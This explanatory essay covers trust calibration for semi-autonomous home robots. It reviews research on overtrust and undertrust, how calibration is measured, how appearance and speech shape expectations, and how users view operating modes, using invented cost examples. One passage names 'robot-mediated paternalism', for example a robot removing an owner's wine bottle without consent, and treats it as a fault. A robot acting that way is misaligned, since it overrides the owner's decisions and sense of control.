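# Trust calibration in semi-autonomous physical assistants, and what demonstration modes can show

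## What calibrated trust in a physical assistant means

A semi-autonomous physical assistant is a robot that performs physical tasks partly by its own decisions and partly under a person's direction or control. Users have to judge what it can do, often before they have seen it work, and they often overestimate or underestimate it. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust in the assistant matches its actual capability. The idea comes from research on workplace automation, where, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts, the problem was to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. Makers of home robots now face the same problem with untrained customers. One possible remedy is a demonstration mode, a session before ordinary use in which the assistant shows its operating modes, capabilities and limits.

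### A robot that fetches things

A home robot that fetches things from the kitchen when its owner asks might have four operating modes, which determine who decides and who acts. In autonomous mode, the robot's software chooses the route, grip and speed. In shared control, the owner chooses the object and approves the grip, and the robot carries out the movement. In remote operation, a person elsewhere sees through the robot's sensors and steers it. In safe stop, the robot stays still until someone releases it.

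Products on sale have a similar structure. 1X's *NEO*, a humanoid home robot, works autonomously by default. For a chore it does not know, such as laundry, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which the company calls Expert Mode. Owners can also pilot it themselves through a phone app and a virtual-reality device. NEO may therefore do a chore well with an expert in control and badly without one. The objects it handles matter as much as the mode it is in. NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, identifies glassware as a hard case and notes that good hands still need reliable autonomy.

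### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, such as handing over a task, leaving the robot unwatched or taking back control.

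Lee and See separate trust from reliance with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An owner believes that the robot rarely drops cups, feels comfortable about sending it, intends to send it, and sends it. Any of these links can fail. An owner who trusts the robot completely may still fetch the cup because walking to the kitchen is quicker than giving the instruction. Another owner may doubt the robot but send it anyway because they are holding a baby. Researchers who treated reliance as trust would misjudge both owners.

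The chain starts with the user's mental model, the working beliefs about what the assistant can do, when it fails and how it decides. Lee and See sort the information that can support trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An owner may know that the fetching robot has never dropped a cup, that it finds the edges of objects by camera, and that its designers meant it for crockery. Each fact supports a different guess about how the robot would handle a wine glass, and the fact about the camera may be the most useful if transparent edges are hard to detect.

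Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, treat trust as a human variable shaped by experience, context and uncertainty, and trustworthiness as a property of the robot in a given context. The two can change independently, as when an advertisement raises an owner's trust without changing the robot. The paper's standard for trustworthiness is broader than a success rate. It requires bounded physical risk, behaviour that people can anticipate, and expectations that fit what the robot has demonstrated.

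Some researchers add that trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports this as the usual sense of "calibrated" or "warranted" trust. Suppose the robot's friendly voice leads its owner to estimate that it succeeds with cups 95% of the time, and the estimate happens to be right. The owner would still have made the same estimate for a clumsier robot with the same voice, and would not lower it if the gripper wore out.

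### Overtrust and undertrust

Overtrust is trust that exceeds the assistant's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, meaning reliance on a machine for something it can't do well, and undertrust to disuse, meaning rejection of help that would have worked. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take over as it crashed an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

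The same pattern holds at home, though the stakes are usually smaller. Malle, Fischer and colleagues argue in *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that people who overestimate a robot face disappointment when they discover its limits, and possibly harm when they discover them too late. They add that a few oversold products that hurt people could destroy consumer trust and bring on stifling regulation. The effects of undertrust are less visible. Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, describe them as unnecessary stress and workload for the user and ineffective use of the robot.

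### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three properties Lee and See use to describe the fit between trust and capability. It is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the robot's success rate ranges from 60% on some objects to 95% on others, but the owner's confidence ranges only from 83% to 87%, resolution is poor because trust barely changes across large differences in capability.

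Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. With high functional specificity, the owner has separate expectations for cups and glasses, and for autonomous mode and remote operation. With high temporal specificity, the owner's trust follows changes from moment to moment, dropping when the kitchen lights are off and the camera sees less. People are capable of at least some specificity. In the laboratory experiments on process control that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Those operators could see that the controllers were separate, but a home robot's skills are all in one body, so its owner may find them harder to tell apart.

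Sanneman (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, applies specificity to a semi-autonomous vehicle with plenty of training data from highways but little from cities. Its user needs "local" trust that is high on highways and lower in cities. Users can't encounter every situation while learning to use a machine, so Sanneman argues that they also need an overall figure, such as miles driven between failures, as a starting point for unfamiliar conditions. The owner of the fetching robot faces an unfamiliar condition the first time they ask for a teapot.

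### When handing over the task pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why these properties matter and why more trust is the wrong goal. In autonomous mode, the robot succeeds 95% of the time with cups and 60% with glassware. Its owner believes it succeeds 85% of the time with both.

Let *p* be the robot's success rate, *c* the cost to the owner of doing the job by hand, and *L* the cost of a failure, including the broken object and the sweeping up. Assume that sending the robot costs nothing and that the owner never drops anything. Delegating then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and it pays when

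(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

With *c* = 1 and *L* = 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The owner's 85% is above it, so the owner sends the robot for everything.

| Object | Actual success | Owner's belief | Gap (belief minus actual) | True expected cost of delegating | Cost by hand | Cheaper choice | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 95% | 85% | −10 points | 0.25 | 1 | Delegate | Delegate |
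| Glassware | 60% | 85% | +25 points | 2 | 1 | By hand | Delegate |

The owner undertrusts the robot with cups, but this does no harm because 85% and 95% are on the same side of the threshold. The owner also overtrusts it with glassware, which adds one unit of loss for every glass.

If the household asks for five cups for every two glasses, the robot's overall success rate is exactly 85%. The owner would estimate this overall rate correctly but be wrong about the rate for every object in the cupboard. The owner's level of trust is right on average but has no resolution or functional specificity.

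A reassuring sales demonstration might raise the owner's belief to 95% for everything. That would correct the belief about cups, where the owner was already choosing well, but widen the error on glassware to 35 points. A general warning might lower both beliefs to 70%, which is still 10 points too high for glassware, and the owner would stop using the robot. Over seven fetches, the household loses 7 units if the owner does everything by hand, compared with 5.25 under the original overtrust and 3.25 if the owner delegates only the cups. The warning therefore leaves the household worse off than before. Raising or lowering trust across the board cannot get this owner to the best result, because the owner has to learn that the robot is more reliable with cups than with glassware.

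The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the cups hold hot tea and a failure costs 10, delegation is worthwhile only above 90%. The owner, still at 85%, now carries the cups by hand although the robot would do it at half the cost, so the underestimate that was harmless before now leads to a worse choice. Other modes can change the calculation too. Suppose a remote operator can raise success with glassware to 95%, for 0.5 units in fees and waiting. With *L* back at 5, the total cost is 0.75, which is lower than the cost of walking to the kitchen. An owner who thinks only in terms of trusting or not trusting the robot will miss that option. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as all-or-nothing is a simplification, and that it is often graded in practice.

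Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which helps people rely on it to the right degree, and they suggest that a simpler and less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice. A fetching robot that refuses all glassware does less than one that manages it 60% of the time, but its owner has only one rule to learn. Raising trust can be justified when users hold back from a machine that works. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, found many healthcare studies that tried to raise trust whatever the system's ability, and guessed that the reason was a general undertrust of automation in medicine. Even in those studies, whether higher trust was an improvement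 depends on how good the system was.

### How researchers measure calibration

Calibration is the match between trust and a system's actual ability, so measuring it requires data on both. A trust questionnaire measures only trust. If an owner scores 5.8 out of 7, that may be too much trust in a poor robot or too little in a good one. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies from their survey of 96 calibration papers if they had no information on the system's actual ability, such as those that only compared trust with and without an explanation.

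Jelínek and Fischer had people play a guessing game with a small humanoid robot, which a hidden operator controlled, and fill in a trust questionnaire after each of five stages. The analysis covered 14 of the 24 participants because technical problems spoiled the other sessions. Trust fell after the robot turned mean or played against its partner, and rose again after it apologised. Moral trust clearly fell, but trust in the robot's performance did not change significantly. So trust can change within a single session, and its parts can change separately. These scores cannot show whether any participant's trust was closer to the robot's real ability at the end than at the start.

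Questionnaires have other weaknesses. Scharowski and Perrig tested one with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that its items measured trust and distrust as two separate factors, not the single quantity its design assumed. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues conclude in *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) that a score on their own trust scale needs to be interpreted in the context of the interaction. Single overall ratings are still common in the field, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), but they cannot record that an owner trusts the robot with cups and doubts it with glasses. People's reports of how well they understand a robot can also differ from their actual understanding, as later experiments on demonstrations show.

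The most direct alternative is the signed gap between the user's estimate of the robot's chance of success, *P*<sub>trust</sub>, and the actual chance, *P*<sub>auto</sub>. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) calls a positive gap overtrust and a negative one undertrust. The gap measures a belief, which precedes the attitude that Lee and See call trust, but anyone can check that belief against the robot's record. Researchers need to measure the gap separately for each kind of task and each mode, because overtrust in one can cancel out undertrust in another. In the household with five cups to every two glasses, a gap of −10 for each cup and +25 for each glass would add up to zero.

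A researcher can also show the user one object at a time and ask how likely the robot is to succeed, as a percentage. A yes-or-no question would not distinguish an owner who believes 85% for everything from one who knows the true rates, 95% for cups and 60% for glasses, because both would answer "yes" each time. The percentages can be graded with the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Over the household's usual mix, the first owner can expect a score of about 0.128 and the second about 0.103.

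The remaining kind of evidence is behaviour. Leaving the robot alone with a wine glass suggests overtrust, while taking control when a cup is in no danger, or never asking for cups, suggests undertrust. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend supplementing questionnaires about how predictable a robot's movements seem with measures of how often people intervene and how accurately they anticipate what it will do. To measure calibration this way, researchers need to know what the best behaviour would have been. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could pass some to an automated aid. The experimenters knew the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, so they could calculate the ideal number of images to delegate. Passing on 18 counted as overtrust, and passing on only 10 as undertrust. The 80% threshold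 provides the same kind of benchmark for the fetching robot.

Only 18 of the 96 papers in that survey measured reliance against an ideal in this way. The most common method was to compare trust between users of a more reliable system and users of a less reliable one, and to count higher trust in the better system as calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this comparison is only relative, since both groups may still trust too much. Other papers correlated trust with reliability, which shows whether trust moves in the right direction but can give a good score to a user who overreacts. Comparing behaviour with an ideal avoids both problems, but behaviour doesn't always reflect trust, since a tired user may delegate to save effort, whatever they think of the machine. Sanneman therefore recommends using a trust scale and a behavioural measure together. The evidence is also limited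 for home robots, because every study in the survey took place in a laboratory or online, where participants didn't have to live with the robot afterwards or pay for anything it broke.

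## What people expect before they use the assistant

An owner who has just unpacked the fetching robot hasn't seen it succeed or fail, but already has some idea of what it can do. Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020), in *Warning*, explain that newcomers form such ideas from a robot's looks and actions, and from loosely related experience such as films. They call the mismatch between these ideas and the robot's real ability an expectation discrepancy. An owner may expect too much, such as that the robot will detect a hot pan when it has no heat sensor, or too little, and never ask it to carry a bowl of soup that it would carry safely.

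### From a first look to a list of abilities

According to Pagliarani and colleagues, people read a robot's appearance quickly and largely automatically, and infer from it what the robot can do and what role it should have. Suppose the fetching robot has two arms, a pair of eyes on a screen and a pleasant voice. Because it looks roughly like a person, its owner expects it to grip with its hands and see with its eyes, even if there is no camera behind them.

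Movement adds to the impression. The robot turns its head towards the cup as the owner talks about it. Between people, following someone's gaze is a sign of understanding what they mean. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot can do the same with a simple algorithm, without understanding the instruction.

The owner then assumes the assistant has abilities that nobody has shown. Malle and colleagues describe two ways this happens. People assume that a robot with an advanced skill also has the basic skills a human would need for it. If a robot says "Hi, how are you?", people expect it to understand speech, though it may be unable to answer the same question. People also assume that skills that go together in humans go together in robots, so they expect a robot that tutors a child to notice when the child is choking. Both assumptions work well with humans, but engineers can build a robot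 with one skill and not the other.

Malle and colleagues report that a robot's torso, arms and fingers lead people to infer that it can perceive, learn, act and communicate, while eyelashes, skin and clothes suggest feelings and a moral sense. A friendlier face should therefore do more to convince the owner that the robot is kind than that it can grip things well.

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) asked people what they expected of a robot before they made an omelette with it. The robot, BERT2, was a humanoid upper body with two arms and an animated face. The analysis covered 21 of the 23 participants, because the robot malfunctioned with the other two. Twenty of the 21 thought it could recognise speech, and 19 thought it could speak. Eight expected to hold a conversation with it, three thought it could juggle, and two thought it could recognise moods.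 Only one of the three versions of the robot in the experiment spoke, and it understood only "yes" and "no".

These answers only partly fit Malle and colleagues' account. Nearly everyone assumed that a robot with a face could hear and understand words, but most did not expect conversation, so they did not simply treat it as a person. The expectation that it could juggle is harder to explain by its resemblance to a person, since few people can juggle. Two of the people who expected juggling later rated their insecurity, stress and annoyance as high as possible with every version of the robot. Their high hopes may have caused their disappointment, but two people are too few to tell.

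### Looking able and looking likeable

A much larger survey, *Design Metaphors for Understanding User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (Dennler, Ruan and colleagues, 2021), separates what people expect a robot to do from how they expect to feel about it. It collected pictures of 165 existing robots. In one online study, 803 people rated social traits, such as how warm, competent and likeable each robot seemed. In another, 805 people rated functional abilities. The average functional ratings, on a scale where zero is neutral, were as follows.

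| Type of body | Seeing, hearing and interpreting | Moving and handling objects | Gestures and facial expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.95 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Machine-like | 0.26 | −0.58 | −0.91 |
| Animal-like | −0.14 | −0.84 | −1.06 |

(The paper prints the animal-like figure for handling objects without its minus sign, but describes it as the lowest of the three.)

Human-like robots got the highest ratings in every column, but even they scored slightly below neutral for moving and handling objects. People rated them higher for perceiving the kitchen than for working in it. Body type explains only about 5% of the variation in ratings for perception and 2% for handling. The ratings were based on still pictures of social robots, many of them only about 25 centimetres tall, so a full-sized humanoid with working hands might do better. Height was the feature that most often helped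 predict the ratings.

Robots that looked good at moving around also tended to look good at seeing and at expressing themselves, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.81 among the three functional ratings. New owners may therefore start with poor functional specificity, because sturdy arms can raise their opinion of the camera.

Likeability and warmth, by contrast, had no significant correlation with any of the functional ratings. Competence was also part of the social survey, but it had a correlation of 0.51 with moving and handling objects. Pagliarani and colleagues cite research in which cuteness directly raised the perceived trustworthiness of robot faces, so an owner could trust a cute robot more without thinking it any more physically capable.

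People's expectations also depend on which object or animal a robot resembles. Dennler and colleagues found that people expected less perception from robots that looked more like a real toy, and more from robots that looked more like a dog. They expected more ability to move and handle things from robots that looked more like a real vacuum cleaner or a cat. Housework was among the two most frequently suggested tasks for about four in ten of the human-like robots and about the same share of the machine-like ones, so people did not need to see a human shape to expect help at home.

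### What a voice adds

In *Perceived Robot Capability* (2015), Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people judge a robot's physical ability by its speech, a social skill that should be little guide to whether it can carry a plate. They filmed a robot fetching a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes nearby. In some videos the robot was silent. In others it gave warnings such as "Be careful, I'm going to move backwards", chatted with the actor about a basketball final, or did both. It dropped the meal in half of the videos. Each of 186 online participants watched two videos and rated, on a seven-point scale, how capable each robot was of 14 mainly physical tasks, including laundry, cooking simple meals and child care.

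Speaking robots scored 4.74 on average and silent ones 4.35, although their physical skill was the same. When participants had to pick the more physically capable of two robots, they chose a speaking robot in 60% of cases. Fetching the meal without dropping it added 1.27 points, more than three times as much as speech. A voice is useful for some of the 14 tasks, such as acting as an alarm and looking after children, so part of the increase from speech may have been reasonable.

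What the robot talked about also seemed to matter. When it succeeded, the chatting robot scored 5.59 and the warning robot 5.18. When it dropped the meal, the chatting robot scored 3.93 and the warning robot 4.14. Cha and colleagues report no significant interaction effect, so this reversal could be chance, but participants' comments suggest an explanation. Some said that the warnings "revealed its limitations", and those who had heard them were less surprised by the accident, while small talk made it seem stranger. Several participants also found the warnings tiresome, which would matter more in a kitchen than in a short video.

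The same researchers tested a real physical improvement by showing 20 people the robot doing the job in 2.3 minutes and in half that time. The average rating rose only from 3.66 to 4.00, which was not statistically significant. That increase of 0.34 is almost as large as the 0.39 for speech, and the speed study was much smaller, so the results don't show that chat impresses people and speed does not. The speed study's numbers are also unreliable, because the paper gives the sample as both 20 and 14 and reports a test that implies 26. The comments are more useful. Participants noticed the extra speed, but some thought the robot was still too slow, and others said that speed made no difference to its ability to do other tasks. A robot that fetches meals quickly may indeed be bad at laundry, and by the same reasoning, talk about basketball should not have affected the ratings either.

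### Robots that can talk about anything

The robot in those videos followed a script. A robot that uses a large language model can talk about almost anything, which might make people more likely to infer physical skill from its speech. They might also be less likely to do so, because many people have now used fluent chatbots that have no body.

People adapt their speech to what they think a robot can understand. *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (2025) compared how conference visitors spoke to two robots. They used more complex sentences with ERICA, the more human-like one, than with TELECO, and the paper suggests that they assumed ERICA could follow them. This evidence of behaviour in a real setting usefully supplements ratings of pictures. However, it concerns what people infer about a robot's language ability from its appearance, while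 the worry about fluent robots is that people will infer manual skill from fluent speech.

*Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a language model with a fixed script as the source of a robot's speech. The robot gave spoken instructions and pointed at objects. Participants rated perceived confidence at 5.6 with the language model and 4.4 with the script, but other usability ratings did not differ significantly. Some complained about inappropriate answers and long delays. One significant difference among several measures is weak evidence, and a confidence rating does not measure skill at a physical task such as handling a cup.

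Fluent speech alone may have little effect on what people expect of an assistant. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), people played an online naming game with a voice that spoke either fluently or with hesitations. The effect on their beliefs about the voice's dialogue ability was uncertain, with wide margins of error. The voice had no body, so the result may not carry over to robots. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), an experiment with British participants, lists chatbot-like conversation and synthetic speech as factors that still need study.

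The experiment with the microwave meal therefore remains the most direct evidence that talk inflates beliefs about physical skill, and the inflation there was small. The evidence on judgement is thinner. Cha and colleagues also used a social scale, with items such as understanding what the user is doing and reporting when something is wrong, and speech raised the average from 2.02 to 4.92. But most of that scale concerns communication, which the speaking robots had just demonstrated. Neither scale has an item on whether the robot would know when to stop, or when to leave a wine glass alone.

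A better test could use the set-up of *AI or Human?* (2025), in which 34 people interacted with a robot controlled by either a person or a language-model system. The robot gave them information in one task and delivered an object in the other. Researchers could vary how well the robot talks in the first task, keep the second the same for everyone, and ask participants before the second task how likely the robot is to deliver the object safely.

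### Fiction and earlier machines

Most people see robots in films long before they use one at home. For *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) interviewed 13 people and surveyed 433 online. In the survey, people with more experience of robots in the media tended to have higher expectations of robots' skills. Those with higher expectations of skills also tended to expect more strongly that robots would become part of society and their own lives. Horstmann and Krämer conclude that the media raise expectations, but a survey cannot rule out the reverse, since people who expect a lot from robots may choose to watch more films about them.

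Fiction also influences what people believe about robots' motives. *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot* reports that people who knew more "bad" fictional robots were more afraid that robots would become superior to humans and threaten them. The same films could therefore raise an owner's opinion of a robot's performance and lower their opinion of its purpose. For example, an owner might believe that the robot could carry anything in the kitchen but still not want it in the house.

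People also base their expectations on robots they have used before and on living animals. In *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, socially isolated college students who had a robot kitten at home drew on the media, other robots they had used and what they knew of kittens. Some were disappointed because they had expected something more novel, while others had assumed it would be familiar and were pleasantly surprised.

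Makers' own videos add to these impressions, usually by showing successes, but a short film can also show difficulties. For a survey reported in *Astro, I'm Home!*, Fischer (2026) filmed the home-monitoring robot Astro after it had spent two months in a home, showing both its tasks and the usability problems that came with them. Viewers watched less than three minutes of this footage before rating how warm and competent Astro seemed.

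### Why low expectations can last

Experience corrects high expectations more easily than low ones. Pagliarani and colleagues describe underestimation as self-reinforcing because people who expect little of a robot use it less, never discover what it can do, and so keep their low opinion of it.

The owner from the earlier calculation illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Sending the robot is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 80%. Suppose its true success rate with soup bowls is 95%, but the owner guesses 60% and holds that guess as firmly as if it came from six successes in ten attempts. The owner would have to see ten more successes in a row just to raise the estimate to 16 out of 20, which is the 80% threshold, but sees none because they carry the bowls by hand.

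Now suppose the owner guesses that the robot succeeds with glassware 95% of the time, when the true rate is 60%, and holds that guess equally firmly. This time the owner sends the robot. After seven glasses, three of them broken, the estimate is down to 79% and the owner stops. The broken glasses show the owner that the guess was too high. An owner who trusts the robot too little doesn't send it, so nothing breaks, but there is also no evidence to correct the guess.

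An owner who doubts that the robot can fetch bowls may still learn by accident that it can, for instance when someone else in the household sends it for them. Seeing it succeed with cups could also help, because people's beliefs about a robot's different functions are closely related. Pagliarani and colleagues note that overestimating a robot is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it can lead to physical contact that the user did not anticipate.

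### Whether first expectations survive use

First impressions would matter only for the first few days if ordinary use quickly replaced them. Syrdal (2018), in *The Impact of Social Expectations towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions*, followed people for more than a few days in two studies at a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Before meeting the robots, participants said how much they would like to interact with them as they would with an equal, a tool under their control or a pet.

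In the first study, 12 people came about once a week for roughly two months. In one task, they moved 100 plastic balls from the kitchen to the living room using only one hand, with or without a robot that could carry some on its tray. By week eight, people who had wanted the robot to be an equal tended to feel that it reduced their physical workload (correlation 0.76). Those who had wanted a controllable tool tended to feel more time pressure with the robot's help (−0.69). Neither correlation was significant in week two or week five.

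Syrdal takes this as a sign that initial expectations persist, but calls the analysis exploratory. The analysis contains 108 correlations, covering two tasks, three sessions, six kinds of workload and three kinds of expectation. Only three were significant at the usual threshold, fewer than the about five expected by chance, so Syrdal's caution is necessary.

The second study's results were more consistent, though it had only nine participants, one of whom dropped out. It ran for nine sessions, two a week. Participants who had most wanted the robot to be an equal at the start tended to rate the whole scenario more favourably throughout, with a correlation of 0.85 in the last session. Participants' wishes also changed little, with a correlation of 0.82 between their first and final answers on equality. The role they felt the robot had actually played was unrelated to what they had first wanted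 (−0.04).

Syrdal favors the explanation that expectations shape how people use a robot, and so how well it works for them. Syrdal also raises the possibility that some people just like robots and gave high ratings throughout. With only nine participants, the study can't establish which explanation is right. The questionnaire also asked what role people wanted the robot to have, and these preferences may last longer than beliefs about what it can do. Someone who wants an obedient tool might still dislike a robot that suggests breakfast, even after learning how well it can grip things.

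## Why users doubt the assistant's judgement and ask who is in control

Someone can believe that the fetching robot has a reliable grip and still not want it moving freely around the kitchen. When asked to clear the table, it might take away tablets that someone needs in the evening. It might start clearing without asking, or carry on when its owner wants it to stop. The owner may also wonder whether a stranger is looking through its cameras. People may describe any of these worries as not trusting the robot, but each calls for different evidence. For example, if the owner sees the robot carry twenty cups without breaking any, they have some evidence that its grip is reliable, but they still don't know who was steering it.

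### Misreading, overstepping and stopping

A robot is more likely to misread a request when the user leaves a lot unsaid. Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, studied this problem with a robotic wall whose three columns slide on two-metre rails and bend into shelves or awnings. In three-hour workshops, 20 people with experience in architecture or design watched the wall move and drew storyboards of how they might use it. Another 12 people then did tasks with the wall while a hidden person supplied its apparent intelligence. Participants wanted to feel in control of their surroundings, yet they expected the wall to work out things they had never told it. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that good control may require giving the system a kind of independence that users sometimes say they distrust.

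One of the study's examples of an ambiguous signal is a muttered complaint about clutter. The speaker may want the table cleared or may be grumbling. Being asked every time soon becomes tiresome, but a robot that guesses will sometimes throw out the wrong papers. The workshop participants were designers aged 24 to 34, so the study is better evidence that this conflict exists than of how common it would be among robot owners.

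Overstepping is a different fault, and better perception would not fix it, because a robot can understand a situation perfectly and still do something that needed permission. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for a robot that acts for the user's supposed benefit when the user doesn't know or doesn't agree. An example would be a robot that removes the wine bottle because its owner has had three glasses.

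Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, review earlier research on who should lead a task that a person and a robot share. Letting the robot lead can make the work more efficient, but people may lose trust when its decisions are unclear or differ from what they expected. Letting the person lead keeps them in control, but they must instruct the robot continuously. Liu and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the person and the robot take turns leading, though this takes more communication. They consider it essential that people can see why a robot acts and can intervene while it is working.

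There is less research on the worry about stopping the robot. Yang and colleagues told participants that the only way to switch off any of the robots in their survey was to flip a switch on the robot itself, which would be of little help to an owner away from home. They didn't ask about stopping separately, but one participant liked being able to teach a robot, test it and "also correct it remotely". A safe-stop mode would help with this worry only if owners know how to trigger it and believe it works.

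### How much control people want

Yang and colleagues surveyed 21 people from an American university, all aged 18 to 34 and 18 of them women. Participants watched a 90-second video of Stretch, a home robot from Hello Robot, and then read about four versions of it. One did chores by itself, sometimes without a command. Another learned chores from its owner's demonstrations, and the owner could take over. A remote professional steered the third and could log in whenever the robot was on. The owner steered the fourth. For each version, participants answered six questions on a five-point scale. Together, these questions measured their sense of agency, or feeling of control over actions and consequences.

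The researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers. The model predicts a score of 3.365 for a robot that its owner steers. Autonomy lowers the score by 0.865, and a third party's involvement lowers it by 1.996. Both deductions apply to a fully autonomous robot, because its manufacturer wrote the program and counts as a third party. The model then adds back 0.980 because the deductions overlap, which gives a fully autonomous robot a predicted score of 1.484.

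| Version of the robot | Acts by itself | Third party | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner steers it | No | None | 3.4 |
| Owner teaches it | Yes | None | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Professional steers it | No | Operator | 1.4 |

Yang and colleagues stress that a third party reduced the sense of agency more than autonomy did. For the buyer of a finished product, though, the manufacturer is involved either way. Participants felt about as little control over a company's software as over a remote professional (the last two rows), with no significant difference between the ratings. Their ratings were a full point higher when they taught the robot themselves. Trust in the operator also helped a great deal. For someone who trusts the third party, the predicted rating for the professionally steered robot rises to 2.6, level with the robot that the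 owner taught.

Participants also ranked the four versions for eight household tasks, two of which the researchers dropped because they had confused people. For watering plants and bringing in the mail, participants favoured the fully autonomous robot and the one the owner taught. More than a third raised concerns about security or trust in these tasks, such as a stranger seeing their packages and perhaps their address. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often wanted to steer the robot themselves. They split over the second choice, with 43% preferring the robot they had taught over the professional. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to steer, with one writing, "I only trust myself here," and the fully autonomous robot came last.

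That preference may be sensible rather than a sign of undertrust. By the earlier formula, if a mistake is 100 times as bad as the effort of doing the job by hand, delegating is worthwhile only when the robot succeeds more than 99% of the time. However, the owner would have to steer the robot just as reliably. Some participants ranked the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted they could operate it effectively, and an anxious parent steering the robot with a phone app might make a worse snack than the software would.

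The survey has two limits that matter for products. Its participants were imagining robots they had never used, and the remote professional it described could log in at any time, which is more intrusive than logging in only for sessions the owner books.

### The same fetch under different labels

In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025) had 36 people use a real robot. Thirty-three were engineering students, nearly all men, and three were university staff. Each used a text chat to ask Toyota's Human Support Robot for a pen. The robot drove to a table, picked up whichever of three pens the participant chose, and brought it back. The paper appeared in December 2025 but describes an October 2020 competition as upcoming, so the experiment is several years older.

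Everyone did this three times and knew the mode in advance. In remote mode, they chatted only with a human helper in another room. In autonomous mode, they chatted only with the robot. In mixed mode, they chatted with both, and the robot asked the helper to take over when it was time to pick up the pen.

The modes differed much less than participants thought. The robot drove itself every time, though in remote mode the helper pretended to steer it. A person also identified the right pen every time by drawing a line over it on the camera image, secretly in autonomous mode. The robot then planned and carried out the grasp, so its movements were almost identical in all three modes. Afterwards, participants ranked the modes from 1 (most) to 3 (least), with these average ranks.

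| What participants ranked | Remote | Mixed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity for the robot | 2.44 | 2.08 | 1.47 |
| Intelligence of the robot | 2.44 | 2.03 | 1.53 |
| Sense of security | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.47 |

Participants thought the robot was most intelligent when they believed it was working alone, although a person was still picking out the pen. They felt more secure when they knew a person was involved. The autonomous mode differed significantly from both other modes on all three questions.

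Some of the difference in perceived intelligence may come from conversation. In remote mode the helper did all the talking, and a robot that never speaks may seem less clever whoever controls its arm. The ratings participants gave straight after each fetch were also less clear-cut. A group of items related to intelligence showed no significant difference between modes. On a scale from anxious (1) to relaxed (5), the autonomous mode averaged 4.06 and the remote mode 3.72, the opposite of the ranking for security. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that participants may have reconsidered what the operator contributed once all three fetches were over.

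### Whose skill the owner has seen

When a robot works alone, each success is evidence about that robot, but when an operator is steering, success also depends on the operator's skill. A user who sees an intact glass on the table can't tell from that how much the operator contributed. Because the operator's contribution varies by mode, performance can change abruptly when the mode changes.

In the earlier invented example, the fetching robot succeeds with glassware 60% of the time alone and 95% of the time with an operator. Suppose it fetches 20 glasses in a month, 15 with an operator and five alone. About 17 should arrive intact, a success rate of 86%. An owner who doesn't know who was steering will assume the robot succeeds 86% of the time alone. Since that is above the 80% threshold, the owner stops paying for the operator. The success rate falls to 60%, and the expected cost of each glass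 rises from 0.75 with the operator to 2 without one.

An owner can also make the opposite mistake and give the operator all the credit. The robot might fetch cups by itself for weeks at a 95% success rate while its owner assumes somebody at the company is controlling it. Those successes would not correct the owner's low opinion of the software.

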